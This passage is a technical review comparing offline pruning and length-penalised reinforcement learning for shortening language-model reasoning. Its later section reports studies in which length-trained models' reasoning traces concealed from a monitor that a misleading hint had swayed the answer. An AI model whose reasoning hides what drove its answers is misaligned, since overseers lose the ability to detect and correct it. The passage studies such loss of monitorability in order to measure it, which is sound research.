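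Deleting steps was at least as accurate as deleting tokens in every row, and it produced shorter answers. The choice of score changed accuracy by at most about 5 points for steps, but a poor choice lowered it by up to 18 points for tokens.

Lyu and colleagues explain this by saying that all the scores agree on a shared backbone of essential steps. Their own overlap figures suggest otherwise. Suppose two methods each keep a random share $k$ of the steps. The steps that both keep, divided by those that either keeps, should come to

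$$\frac{k^2}{2k - k^2} = \frac{k}{2-k}.$$

For $k$ = 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the overlap expected by chance is 0.82, 0.54 and 0.33. The measured overlap between LLMLingua-2 and entropy was about the same, at 0.75, 0.53 and 0.36. A better reading is that many different selections of steps work about equally well, which agrees with the frozen-model finding that random sentences do as well as sentences chosen by entropy.

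Steps can still depend on one another, as the Natalia example showed. On mathematics, deleting half of each short trace with either method lowered the score by at least 17 points. Pruning does less harm on general questions. On graduate-level science and academic exams, the same model scored 37.7% after training on traces that LLMLingua-2 had cut by half, compared with 35.4% after training on full traces.

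With long traces, neither kind of deletion had a clear effect on accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.1% on three mathematics sets after training on full traces from LIMO, a small collection of long solutions. After training on traces with half the text removed, it scored between 23% and 29%, depending on the method. Lyu and colleagues infer that long traces repeat their essential content so often that almost any moderate cut leaves a copy of it. Changing how many reflective steps they deleted also made little difference. But a model that learned little from the traces would also be little affected by gaps in them, and 27% is a low score for this model family.

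Using LLMLingua-2 to remove half the training text shortened the model's answers by only 19% when it removed tokens and 28% when it removed steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore advise measuring output length directly when training on long traces, because the share of text removed from the training set tends to overestimate how much shorter the answers will be.

It makes sense to delete whole steps if the trace divides cleanly into them, and to spend little effort choosing a score. Deleting tokens is better suited to short, wordy solutions that the model wrote itself. It should exempt numbers, operators and logical words such as "if" and "not", and start at a ratio of 0.8 or 0.9. The training data should also include some unpruned traces. Every model trained in these studies began as a conventional one, so none of the results show what happens when a reasoning model learns from pruned versions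 of its own long traces.

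## Testing whether a pruned model still reasons as well

The reflection model that Chen and colleagues trained solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, one fewer than before training, so its accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%. A difference of one problem is too small to show whether the model got worse, and many of the accuracy changes in studies of offline pruning are about the same size.

### How much of a difference is noise

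Accuracy $A$ on $N$ problems has a standard error of $\sqrt{A(1-A)/N}$, which is 9.1 percentage points when $A$ is 45% and $N$ is 30. If the two models had taken separate 30-problem tests, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 13 points.

Giving both models the same problems helps because some problems are hard for both. Two sources of noise remain: luck in sampling, and the fact that training changes the model's chances more on some problems than on others. With $K$ samples per problem from each model, the standard error of the difference is about

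$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 2v/K}{N}}.$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of solving a given problem, $v$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all problems, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation, across problems, of the true change in $p$.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) ran one model on AIME 2024 sixteen times, with eight samples per problem each time. Average accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across runs, which implies that $v$ is roughly 0.1. The table uses that value and a guess of 10 points for $\tau$. The last column is for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

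| Samples per problem | Standard error with 30 problems | Problems needed to detect a 2-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 points | 4,100 |
| 4 | 4.5 points | 1,200 |
| 16 | 2.7 points | 440 |
| 64 | 2.1 points | 260 |

Sampling each problem repeatedly helps a lot, but it can't replace testing on more problems. With only 30 problems, even unlimited samples would leave a standard error of 1.8 points, and the smallest loss the test could reliably detect would be about 5 points.

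If the original and pruned models each answer every problem once, only answers that switch between right and wrong help show whether accuracy fell. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) reports switches in both directions on MATH500. If 10% of answers switch, reliably detecting a 2-point loss in accuracy takes about 2,000 problems. MATH500 has 500, which is enough to reliably detect only losses of about 4 points or more.

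McNemar's test compares how many problems changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. It isn't suitable for pooled repeated runs because, as *KACE* (2026) points out, it would treat several attempts at one problem as independent and overstate the certainty. A better method is to average each model's scores on each problem, subtract one model's average from the other's, and bootstrap the differences by redrawing the problems with replacement thousands of times to get a confidence interval.

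*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in scores across 20 runs. The upper figure is probably a range, because with independent samples the standard deviation of a single run on 30 problems can't exceed 9.1 points. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise in either case, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) uses 50 runs on AIME 2025.

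Training also adds noise. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) repeated offline preference training with five random seeds, and results on AIME 2024 and AMC23 varied about as much between seeds as between methods. A practitioner with enough compute should therefore prune the model two or three times with different seeds before concluding that one recipe is better than another.

### The test procedure

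1. Run both models on the same problems with the same prompt, sampling settings and scorer, and draw at least 8 samples per problem. Decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable. The pruned model fails if the confidence interval includes a larger loss, because a non-significant result on a small test doesn't rule one out.
2. Set the output limit high enough for at least 95% of the original model's traces to finish, and record the share that finish for each model. If the pruned model's advantage disappears at a higher limit, it came from finishing in time. If fewer of its traces finish, look for loops like those in models trained on TokenSkip data.
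3. Plot accuracy against average tokens for both models at several output limits, and add the original model with a prompt asking for brevity. If the pruned model is no better than the original at the same length, the training was unnecessary.
4. Compare accuracy and length at each level of difficulty, since easy problems can hide a loss on hard ones. If the original model's success rate defines the levels, use separate samples to assign them. Otherwise, problems on which the original was merely unlucky end up in the hardest group, and the pruned model seems to improve there.
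5. Test subjects, languages and safety behaviour that the training data didn't cover. A loss here means that training changed more than length.
6. Measure the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. If the models match at $k=1$ but the pruned one falls behind at larger $k$, it has lost some of its ability to find alternative solutions.
7. Insert mistakes into partial traces and let each model continue. A lower recovery rate means that the pruned model has become worse at correcting itself.
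8. Check whether readers can follow the traces and whether a monitor can tell what influenced the answer. Final-answer accuracy can stay the same while both get worse.

### Unfinished traces and hard problems

Output limits affect wrong answers more than right ones because wrong answers tend to be longer. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses per question from QwQ, LIMO and several DeepSeek-R1 models. On questions that a model answered correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others, the wrong responses were longer on average, for every model and test set. If a pruned model makes more mistakes, its reasoning can therefore appear less shortened than it is, as happened with R1-Compress. Comparing length only on problems that both the original and pruned models solve avoids this.

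In the same study, accuracy on AIME fell considerably with limits below about 16,000 tokens. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before training scored 29.4% on AIME 2025 with a limit of 8,192 tokens in *CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), but 37.9% with a limit of about 16,000 in *ConPress* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The best trained version in *CLORE* reached 33.7%, less than the untrained model at the higher limit, so its whole apparent gain could come from more answers finishing within the limit. *CLORE* also tests models trained with ThinkPrune at even lower limits, which makes the rows in its results table hard to compare.

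*ConPress*, an offline method, puts three questions in one prompt, which makes the model reason more briefly about each, and then fine-tunes the model on the shortest correct traces. Deng and colleagues also trained the 7B model with DPO on its shortest and longest correct samples. The DPO model's accuracy barely changed on GSM8K, from 90.2% to 90.0%, but fell from 37.9% to 32.1% on AIME 2025. With eight samples per problem, the formula above gives a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the AIME drop is only suggestive. But the output limit should have favoured the DPO model because its traces are shorter, which makes a real loss more likely.

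Results by difficulty should include the number of tokens saved as well as the percentage. *ExpThink* (2026), an RL method, shortens responses to easy problems by a larger percentage, but it saves about 4,740 tokens per response on the hardest level of MATH500 and 1,767 on the easiest. So most of the saving can come from problems where the extra reasoning is most likely to matter.

It also helps to check where in the trace the saving comes from. Deng and colleagues counted the 7B model's thinking tokens before its first correct answer:

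| Test set | Before the answer, original → pruned | After the answer, original → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1,681 → 1,038 | 1,320 → 365 |
| AIME 2025 | 7,791 → 5,480 | 771 → 609 |

On MATH500, 60% of the text that *ConPress* removed came after the answer. On AIME only 7% did, so the method mostly shortened the search for a solution. AIME accuracy stayed almost the same, at 37.5%, but on hard problems pruning removes more than redundant rechecking, contrary to the common claim.

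A useful simple baseline for the accuracy-against-length curve is to skip thinking on a random share of questions. The untrained 7B model scored 91.6% on MATH500 with 3,136 tokens when it reasoned normally, and 79.4% with 779 tokens when its thinking section was left empty. Skipping thinking on a random 60% of questions would therefore average about 1,720 tokens and score about 84%. The *ConPress* model scored 92.4% at that length, so its training achieved much more than this baseline would.

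### Outside the training domain

Token savings from training on mathematics seem to transfer fairly well to science. On MMLU-STEM, which covers 19 science and engineering subjects, *ConPress* cut tokens by 37% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 33% for the R1-distilled 7B model. Accuracy fell by 0.4 and 1.1 points, respectively.

Safety behaviour is less predictable. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), Zeng, Chen and colleagues, a different group from the 2025 study's, tested the published O1-Pruner version of QwQ-32B-Preview on 400 harmful requests. The share of safe responses fell from 64.2% to 54.2%, a drop of 40 responses that is probably too large to be chance. The same model became better at recognizing unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on a test in 29 languages rose from 61.3% to 69.0%, but its responses on that test were 24% longer rather than shorter.

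The study's combined score hides the safety loss, much as AES can hide a loss of accuracy. The score is the square of the ratio of new to old performance, multiplied by the square root of the ratio of old to new length. O1-Pruner gets 1.02 for safety, which counts as a net benefit, because its responses to harmful requests were half as long as before.

In the study, Qwen3-8B's score with TokenSkip fell from 65.9% to 60.3% on the multilingual test and from 68.8% to 65.3% on safety. These figures may not apply to TokenSkip as Xia and colleagues designed it, because the original method fine-tunes the model, while the figures come from a reproduction labeled training-free in the study.

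### The chance of one right answer in k

Two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how many problems they solve when given several attempts. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second, so both average 50%. With eight samples per problem, the first model will almost certainly solve both problems at least once, while the second will still solve only one.

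The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. For a problem with $c$ correct answers among $n$ samples, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 correct answers among 16 samples, pass@8 is 77%. Drawing many more than $k$ samples is best because pass@k is noisy. In the repeated AIME test from *Stepwise Think-Critique*, pass@8 had a standard deviation of 5.5 points when each run drew eight samples.

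Fine-tuning on a single short trace per question may well narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained models on GSM8K solutions, half in ordinary language and half in code. When each problem appeared with only one kind of solution, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k at large $k$ rose and then fell sharply. The fall was small when each problem appeared with both kinds. The overall mixture was the same in both cases, so the lack of alternative solutions for each problem seems to have caused the sharp fall.

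Fine-tuning on the shortest correct sample also trains the model on one solution per problem. But Nguyen and colleagues did not study shortening, and a model's own short traces may differ less in method than code and prose do. Nobody seems to have measured pass@k before and after offline pruning. A test should compare the models at equal $k$ and also at equal total tokens, because a model that writes half as much can draw twice as many samples with the same number of tokens. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), a study of RL training for mathematical proofs, no model was best at every $k$, so the choice of model depends on how many attempts users will make.

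### Checking and correcting mistakes

Counting words such as "wait" is a quick first check. *ExpThink* cut such words by 78.8% and reasoning steps by 63.1%, so each step had about 43% fewer of them on average, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. *ConPress* also made checking and exploration less frequent per 100 words but left planning about the same. So at least one offline method reduces visible checking by more than the shorter length alone would.

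Losing some checks may be harmless, because many checks don't correct anything. In the 2025 study of o1-like models, Zeng and colleagues repeatedly prompted models to revise their AIME solutions. The models turned wrong answers into right ones less than 10% of the time, and QwQ and the smallest R1 model more often did the reverse. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model trained to judge solutions became better at catching mistakes while reasoning and needed fewer tokens.

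A judge model can help separate useful checks from empty ones. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) includes a prompt for a judge to count checks and changes of approach and assess whether they contributed to the right answer. The judge still has to guess what would have happened without them.

Planting a mistake gives more direct evidence. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserts an error into a model's reasoning and measures how often the model recovers. All the models recovered some of the time, and two conventional models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, roughly matched QwQ on MATH500. One can test a pruned model by giving it and the original the same faulty openings. The test should also include some correct openings, because a model that changes course at random will recover from some mistakes but also ruin sound solutions.

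The closest result for offline pruning comes from SteadyThought, which improved recovery from incorrect openings, but it specifically teaches a model which approaches to pursue. Shortest-correct fine-tuning, O1-Pruner and token pruning don't appear to have had a comparable test.

### Whether people can still read the trace

*CLORE* reports one of the few direct measurements of legibility after training for shorter traces. It is an online RL method in which a second model edits correct traces, deleting repetition, unreadable text and anything after the solution. Training then rewards the edited versions. In one example, the second model deleted broken code mixed with stray words in several languages.

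To measure legibility, Wu and colleagues had three commercial models estimate what percentage of each trace was unreadable or irrelevant, whether or not the answer was correct. They also measured repeated phrases and the share of each trace that came after the answer. Adding *CLORE* to standard RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered all three measures, whereas standard RL alone had increased repetition.

This result is expected because the editor deletes the same kinds of text that the judges look for. It shows that shorter traces can be cleaner, but not that shortening alone makes them so. The judges also don't test whether a reader could find a mistake. To test that, a practitioner could plant errors in traces from the original and pruned models and compare how many errors readers find in each set.

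No offline method seems to have been tested for legibility in this way. The test matters most for token pruning, because a line such as "48 / 2 24 May" is easy to interpret in a solution to a short word problem, but a long proof in that style may not be.

### Whether a monitor can tell what influenced the answer

A readable trace can still mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used RL to train three models with three kinds of length pressure and tested 15 combinations of model and setting.

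Their faithfulness test asks whether reading a trace helps another model predict the first model's answer to a related question. If $a_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the trace and $a_1$ its accuracy with it, the score is

$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

A rise from 70% to 79%, for example, scores 0.30. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, mostly because the trained models answered the same question less consistently, and no trace could make that variation predictable. Changes in the score tracked changes in consistency much more closely than changes in length. On Qwen3-8B, one method cut traces by 65% and the score rose slightly.

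To test monitorability, they added something to the prompt that might sway the answer, then had a monitor read only the trace and judge whether the addition had swayed the answer. Traces up to 70% shorter still revealed when a model was adapting its answer to the user's views. Results were worse for medical questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most doctors choose a particular wrong option. At the tightest length setting, monitorability fell by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for all three models. The monitor judged that the trace ignored the hint in 40% of Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the hinted answer, compared with 6% before training.

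The loss depended more on how much training had shortened the traces than on their final length. A fixed minimum length is therefore a poor safeguard, and a heavily pruned model needs this test even if its traces are still long.

Earlier results are mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues that found no consistent effect from a word-count penalty, and a 2026 study by Kaufmann and colleagues in which a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks. In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that shortening reasoning with prompts alone made models less consistent across settings, easier to sway with hints, and more likely to give explanations that didn't match their reasoning.

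None of these studies tested an offline-pruned model, and no published work seems to measure the faithfulness or monitorability of one. Offline pruning could do less harm, since most methods train the model to imitate traces it already writes instead of repeatedly rewarding shorter ones. But the shortest traces might also be the most likely to omit the real reason for an answer. The tests need only the model's outputs, so a practitioner can run them on any pruned model. The easiest one to start with is the consistency check, which involves asking each question ten times and counting how often the model gives its most common answer.

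## Offline pruning compared with reinforcement learning under a length penalty

Offline pruning and RL with a length penalty can both shorten traces a lot, and both can lower accuracy. A fair comparison would start from one model, train on the same problems with the same number of generated tokens, and test with the same output limit. It would also run each method at several strengths, because a heavier penalty or shorter training traces move a model along a curve of accuracy against length. A difference between single runs may only reflect how strongly each method was set to shorten traces.

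### Four ways to shorten Kimi k1.5

Moonshot AI published an early comparison in *Kimi k1.5* (2025), its January technical report on the model of that name. Responses had grown much longer during ordinary RL, so the company added a length term to the reward. In a group of responses to one question, with lengths between $T_{\min}$ and $T_{\max}$, a correct response of $T_i$ tokens gets

$$b_i = 0.5 - \frac{T_i - T_{\min}}{T_{\max} - T_{\min}},$$

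and a wrong one gets $\min(0, b_i)$. If all the responses have the same length, the term is zero. For lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, correct responses get 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and wrong ones get 0, 0 and −0.5. Unlike O1-Pruner's reward, this one never pays a wrong answer for being short.

Moonshot AI multiplies the length term by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward of 1 or 0. For any weight below 2, the longest correct response still scores higher than the shortest wrong one. But the term depends only on where a response's length falls within its group. Correct responses of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens get 0.5 and −0.5, the same as responses of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens would, so the pressure to shorten doesn't ease as traces approach the minimum a problem needs. In preliminary experiments, the penalty also slowed early training, so Moonshot AI switched it on later.

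The company then tried four ways of getting a short-reasoning model:

- Weight averaging: average the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-answer model, with no training.
- Shortest rejection sampling: shortest-correct fine-tuning with eight responses per question.
- DPO: use the shortest correct response as the chosen one, and reject longer wrong responses and correct responses 1.5 times as long.
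- RL: pick a model with a good balance of accuracy and length after ordinary RL, then run a second phase with the length reward and a much lower limit on response length.

RL gave the highest accuracy relative to response length. The resulting model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, averaged over eight runs, with 3,272 tokens per response. The flagship long-reasoning model scored 77.5%, but the RL model seems to have started from a weaker model, so the gap doesn't measure the accuracy lost to shortening.

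The comparison isn't a fair test of offline pruning. Moonshot AI applied shortest rejection sampling to the weight-averaged model, so that result combines two methods and starts from a different model than the others. RL also had an extra phase of fresh sampling, which probably took far more computation than fine-tuning on one response out of eight. The ranking shows which method worked best on one company's model, but not how much of the advantage came from the length reward.

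### Equal length and equal accuracy on two small models

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair test by comparing ten existing methods and its own on two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with an output limit of 32,768 tokens. The table gives averages over GSM8K, MATH500, AMC23, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for the methods that train on shorter or shortened traces. "Fixed" and "fresh" describe where each method, as originally published, gets its training samples.

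| Method | Samples | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.0%, 10,178 tokens | 73.3%, 8,199 tokens |
| Shortest-correct SFT | Fixed | 55.6%, 7,892 | 71.6%, 8,089 |
| TokenSkip | Fixed | 28.7%, 19,378 | 55.6%, 12,838 |
| O1-Pruner | Fixed | 57.2%, 4,787 | 72.8%, 7,162 |
| ThinkPrune | Fresh | 56.8%, 2,806 | 69.7%, 4,188 |
| L1 | Fresh | 57.8%, 2,268 | 67.3%, 2,356 |
| ER-RL | Fresh | 58.3%, 5,811 | 71.7%, 5,472 |
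| LASER | Fresh | 59.8%, 4,909 | 72.8%, 3,660 |
| On-policy SFT | Fresh | 59.9%, 2,186 | 72.8%, 2,454 |

ThinkPrune rewards only correct responses that fit within a length limit. L1 trains the model to meet a length that the user sets, ER-RL gives shorter correct responses a larger reward, and LASER adds a bonus based on a target length that it adjusts during training. Zhao and colleagues classify O1-Pruner as RL because of its reward, although its published version trains on a fixed dataset.

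RL did better than offline pruning in the two results that allow a direct comparison, both between LASER and O1-Pruner. On the 1.5B model, they used about the same number of tokens, and LASER scored 2.6 points higher. On the 7B model, they had the same accuracy, and LASER used about half as many tokens. But other RL methods lost more accuracy than O1-Pruner on the 7B model. L1 lost 6.0 points and ThinkPrune lost 3.6, compared with 0.5 for O1-Pruner. Shortest-correct SFT lost 1.7 points on the same model and saved only 1% of the tokens.

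The paper reports sampling 64 responses to each of the 30 AIME problems, but nearly all its AIME scores are multiples of 1/150, which implies only five. With so few responses, a gap of less than about 3 points in the average over the five tests could be chance. LASER's accuracy lead over O1-Pruner on the smaller model is therefore only suggestive, but its token savings on the larger model are much too big to be noise.

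TokenSkip had the worst result. Training the 1.5B reasoning model on pruned versions of its own long traces halved its accuracy and nearly doubled the length of its outputs. The scoring classifier can process only 512 tokens at a time, so Zhao and colleagues split each trace into chunks and pruned them separately. This may have made the damage worse, but the longer outputs resemble the loops that Yuan and colleagues found in conventional models.

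The same tests include pass@k, which the original studies of these offline methods lack. The untrained 7B model solved 84.6% of problems at least once, compared with 82.6% after shortest-correct SFT, 86.1% after O1-Pruner, 84.2% after LASER and 79.8% after ThinkPrune. These differences are uncertain with so few samples, but they don't suggest that offline pruning narrows a model's range of solutions more than RL does.

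### Offline baselines that barely changed the model

In Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, the offline methods hardly shortened responses at all. For SFT, the researchers used the two shortest of eight correct responses. For DPO, they built pairs from the shortest, second-shortest and longest correct ones. Their own RL method adds a length penalty that depends on an estimate of each question's difficulty. They also tried a prompt that asks for only a minimal draft of each step. These are the results on MATH500:

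| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8%, 3,187 tokens | 81.6%, 3,895 tokens |
| DPO | 88.8%, 3,181 | 82.6%, 3,898 |
| SFT | 90.0%, 3,185 | 83.2%, 3,638 |
| Draft prompt | 90.0%, 1,786 | 82.8%, 3,782 |
| RL | 92.2%, 1,355 | 83.4%, 1,360 |

DPO had essentially no effect on length for either model. SFT had no effect on the 4B model and a small one on the 8B model, where it also shortened GSM8K responses by 16%. RL cut length by more than half on both models.

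These offline results probably reflect the settings more than the methods. If training on short traces changes response length by less than 1%, the most likely reason is that it barely changed the model. DPO worked much better for Hong and colleagues, as did SFT for Lorup. But Wan and colleagues aren't the only researchers to get a weak result from DPO, so practitioners can't count on it working without a search for good settings.

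The experiment also favoured RL in two ways. Wan and colleagues stopped RL at step 60 after looking at accuracy and length on MATH500, which is one of the test sets, and accuracy dropped sharply right after that step. They also limited the context to about 8,000 tokens, which helps whichever model writes least. On AIME 2025, RL raised Qwen3-4B from 26.7% to 43.3%. But Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, measured 49.5% for the same untrained model under a longer limit, where its responses averaged 12,759 tokens. The apparent gain could therefore come entirely from responses that now finish within the limit.

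### When a stronger penalty costs more accuracy

Wang and colleagues make the most direct case against length penalties. They trained with a penalty on responses above a fixed length and with Moonshot AI's group-based reward, giving each a weight of 0.5, 1 or 2. A larger weight shortened responses faster but lost more accuracy on hard competition problems for the same reduction in length.

They explain this by tracking the correlation between length and correctness among the responses to each question. At first the correlation was negative, so shorter responses were more often right and rewarding brevity mostly favoured correct answers. As training went on, the correlation moved towards zero, and short responses became hardly more likely to be right than long ones, but the length penalty remained just as strong.

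The table gives averages over seven mathematics sets. "Correctness only" is ordinary RL with no length term.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4%, 8,809 tokens | 68.9%, 9,250 tokens | 55.6%, 7,624 tokens |
| Correctness only | 69.5%, 5,689 | 70.6%, 5,998 | 60.6%, 7,384 |
| Fixed-length penalty | 66.3%, 4,712 | 67.6%, 4,311 | 61.6%, 5,585 |
| Group-based penalty | 60.3%, 2,993 | 64.4%, 3,967 | 60.6%, 5,792 |

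Compared with correctness-only RL, the group-based penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points on Qwen3-4B but did not lower it on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. One reason may be that it removed only 24% of the distilled model's tokens, compared with 66% of Qwen3-4B's. A penalty that is harmless on one model can therefore be much too strong on another.

Correctness-only RL shortened the Qwen3 models' responses by 35% even though the reward had no length term, probably because training limited each response to 8,192 tokens. A response that hits the limit gives no answer and receives no reward, so the limit acts as a hidden length penalty. A study that compares offline pruning with "plain" RL should therefore state the token limits used in both training and testing.

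The correlation is also useful offline, as a simpler version of the accuracy check behind O1-Pruner. A practitioner can compute it for each question in a fixed collection before training. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show that a particular trace is too long.

The reward in Wan and colleagues can rank wrong answers above right ones, much as an oversized $\lambda$ does in the simplest length penalty. As printed, it is $1 - p$ for a correct response and $-0.2 - p$ for a wrong one, with

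$$p = \min\!\left(0.5,\ \frac{T}{9000}\right)(D + 0.8),$$

where $D$ runs from 0.2 for easy questions to 1.8 for the hardest. On a question with $D = 1.8$, a correct response of 4,500 tokens scores 1 − 0.5 × 2.6 = −0.3. A wrong response of 100 tokens scores about −0.23. The penalty is heaviest on hard questions, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do, and it may have contributed to the sharp drop after step 60.

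### Penalties that spare unsolved problems

Supporters of RL can reply that these failures come from penalizing every response, including those to problems the model can't yet solve reliably. In Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, the penalty applies to a question only if all the current responses to it are correct. Let $m$ be the median length of those responses and $M$ the longest. A response of $T$ tokens then gets

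$$r_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T \le m,\\[2pt] -\dfrac{T-m}{M-m} & \text{if } m < T \le M. \end{cases}$$

If four correct responses have 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the median is 1,750. The first two keep their full reward of 1, the third gets 0.8 and the fourth gets 0. If any of the four were wrong, the length penalty wouldn't apply to any of them. The penalty therefore doesn't favor quick guesses or shorter reasoning on problems the model sometimes gets wrong.

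Hong and colleagues used the same idea offline by keeping only questions that the model had solved in all 16 attempts. The RL version, by contrast, updates the list as the model changes, so if shortening makes the model start failing a question, the penalty on that question disappears in the next batch that includes it.

Li and colleagues trained MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, and measured the cost at several points:

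| Training step | Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 points |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 points |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 points |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 points |

Shortening the text by a fifth therefore hardly hurt performance, but removing another fifth did. Two penalties that applied to every question shortened responses more slowly and gave a worse trade-off between length and performance. These penalties started only at 18,000 and 26,000 tokens, so part of the difference in speed comes from where Li and colleagues set the thresholds. Cutting responses off at the target length, instead of penalizing them gradually, made training unstable and produced long, repetitive outputs.

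At a checkpoint that had lost 3 points on AIME, responses were also 42% shorter on MATH500 and 35% shorter on GPQA-Diamond, and each score fell by less than a point. On LiveCodeBench, responses were 32% shorter and the score rose by 3.7 points. Li and colleagues attribute that gain to the 18% of programs that used to exceed the output limit and now fit within it.

They recommend finishing with another phase of correctness-only RL to recover the lost accuracy. This works, but it reverses most of the reduction in length. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 15 steps of compression cut length by 21%, and the recovery phase brought the net reduction down to 10%. After a second cycle, accuracy was more than a point above its starting value and length was only 3% below. MiMo-7B-RL also ended 3% shorter than it began. The paper's reported 20–40% shorter responses with comparable accuracy therefore describe the compressed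 checkpoints better than the models produced by the full recipe.

ExpThink limits the penalty differently, using the shortest correct responses from earlier in training as its length targets, so every target is a length at which the model has already answered that question correctly. A penalty could also count only the tokens after the first correct answer, which would leave the search for a solution unpenalized. That is the cautious choice for hard problems, but it would save few tokens on them, since nearly all the text that *ConPress* removed on AIME came before the answer.

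*Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the length penalty automatically. Its models replace some stretches of reasoning with internal vectors, and the penalty on the remaining text rises or falls to keep the mix of text and vectors near a target. On grade-school problems, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 77.1% with 15.5 tokens, while a model trained only for correctness scored 77.3% with 29.7. Ordinary reasoning traces are much longer, so these results may not carry over to them. But the same kind of control could raise the weight on correctness whenever accuracy fell below the reference model's.

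### Reducing RL to fine-tuning on fresh samples

On-policy SFT, the best performer in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, has no graded length penalty. They arrived at it by removing parts of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the RL algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO draws $G$ responses to a question and weights each by how its reward compares with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R},$$

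where $\bar R$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. It raises the probability of responses with a positive $A_i$ and lowers that of the rest. A separate term keeps the model close to a reference model.

The simplification goes like this:

1. Remove the term that ties the model to the reference model. It guards against mistakes in a learned reward model, and here a program checks correctness and length directly.
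2. Stop dividing by $s_R$. When the responses to a question are nearly equally good, $s_R$ is tiny and the division exaggerates differences that hardly matter.
3. Stop subtracting $\bar R$.
4. Set the reward to 1 if the response is correct and has at most $L$ tokens, and to 0 otherwise.

Every remaining weight is 1 or 0, so the update becomes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\,:\,C_i=1,\;T_i\le L}\ \frac{1}{T_{\max}}\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

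where $T_{\max}$ is now the longest kept response in the batch. This is the SFT gradient on responses that pass a filter. The only difference from ordinary SFT is that the current model writes new responses before each update.

Dividing by $T_{\max}$ was essential. Dividing by each response's own length gives the tokens of short responses more weight, and this made both length and accuracy collapse to almost nothing after about 250 steps. With $T_{\max}$ as the divisor and a limit of 3,500 tokens, on-policy SFT shortened the 1.5B model's responses by 79% and the 7B model's by 70%, with no clear change in average accuracy. The 7B model could still produce longer responses when a problem required them. On AIME 2025 it averaged 4,039 tokens, more than any response it had trained on.

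Step 3 seems to throw away the negative examples, because no response now has a negative weight. For fresh samples this makes less difference than one would expect. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples, so subtracting any constant $b$ from the reward leaves the expected update unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

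On average, making the good responses more likely already makes the others less likely by the right amount. Subtracting the mean reward only makes the update less noisy.

The identity requires samples from the current model. With a fixed collection of traces, it holds for the first update and then gradually fails as training makes the model differ from the one that wrote them. This may explain why rejected traces help so much in some offline studies and may be unnecessary online. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that on-policy SFT worked only at a sampling temperature of 1.0, where tokens are drawn with exactly the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shortened responses too much and hurt accuracy, and higher ones made training diverge.

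### Fresh samples, negative examples or the reward?

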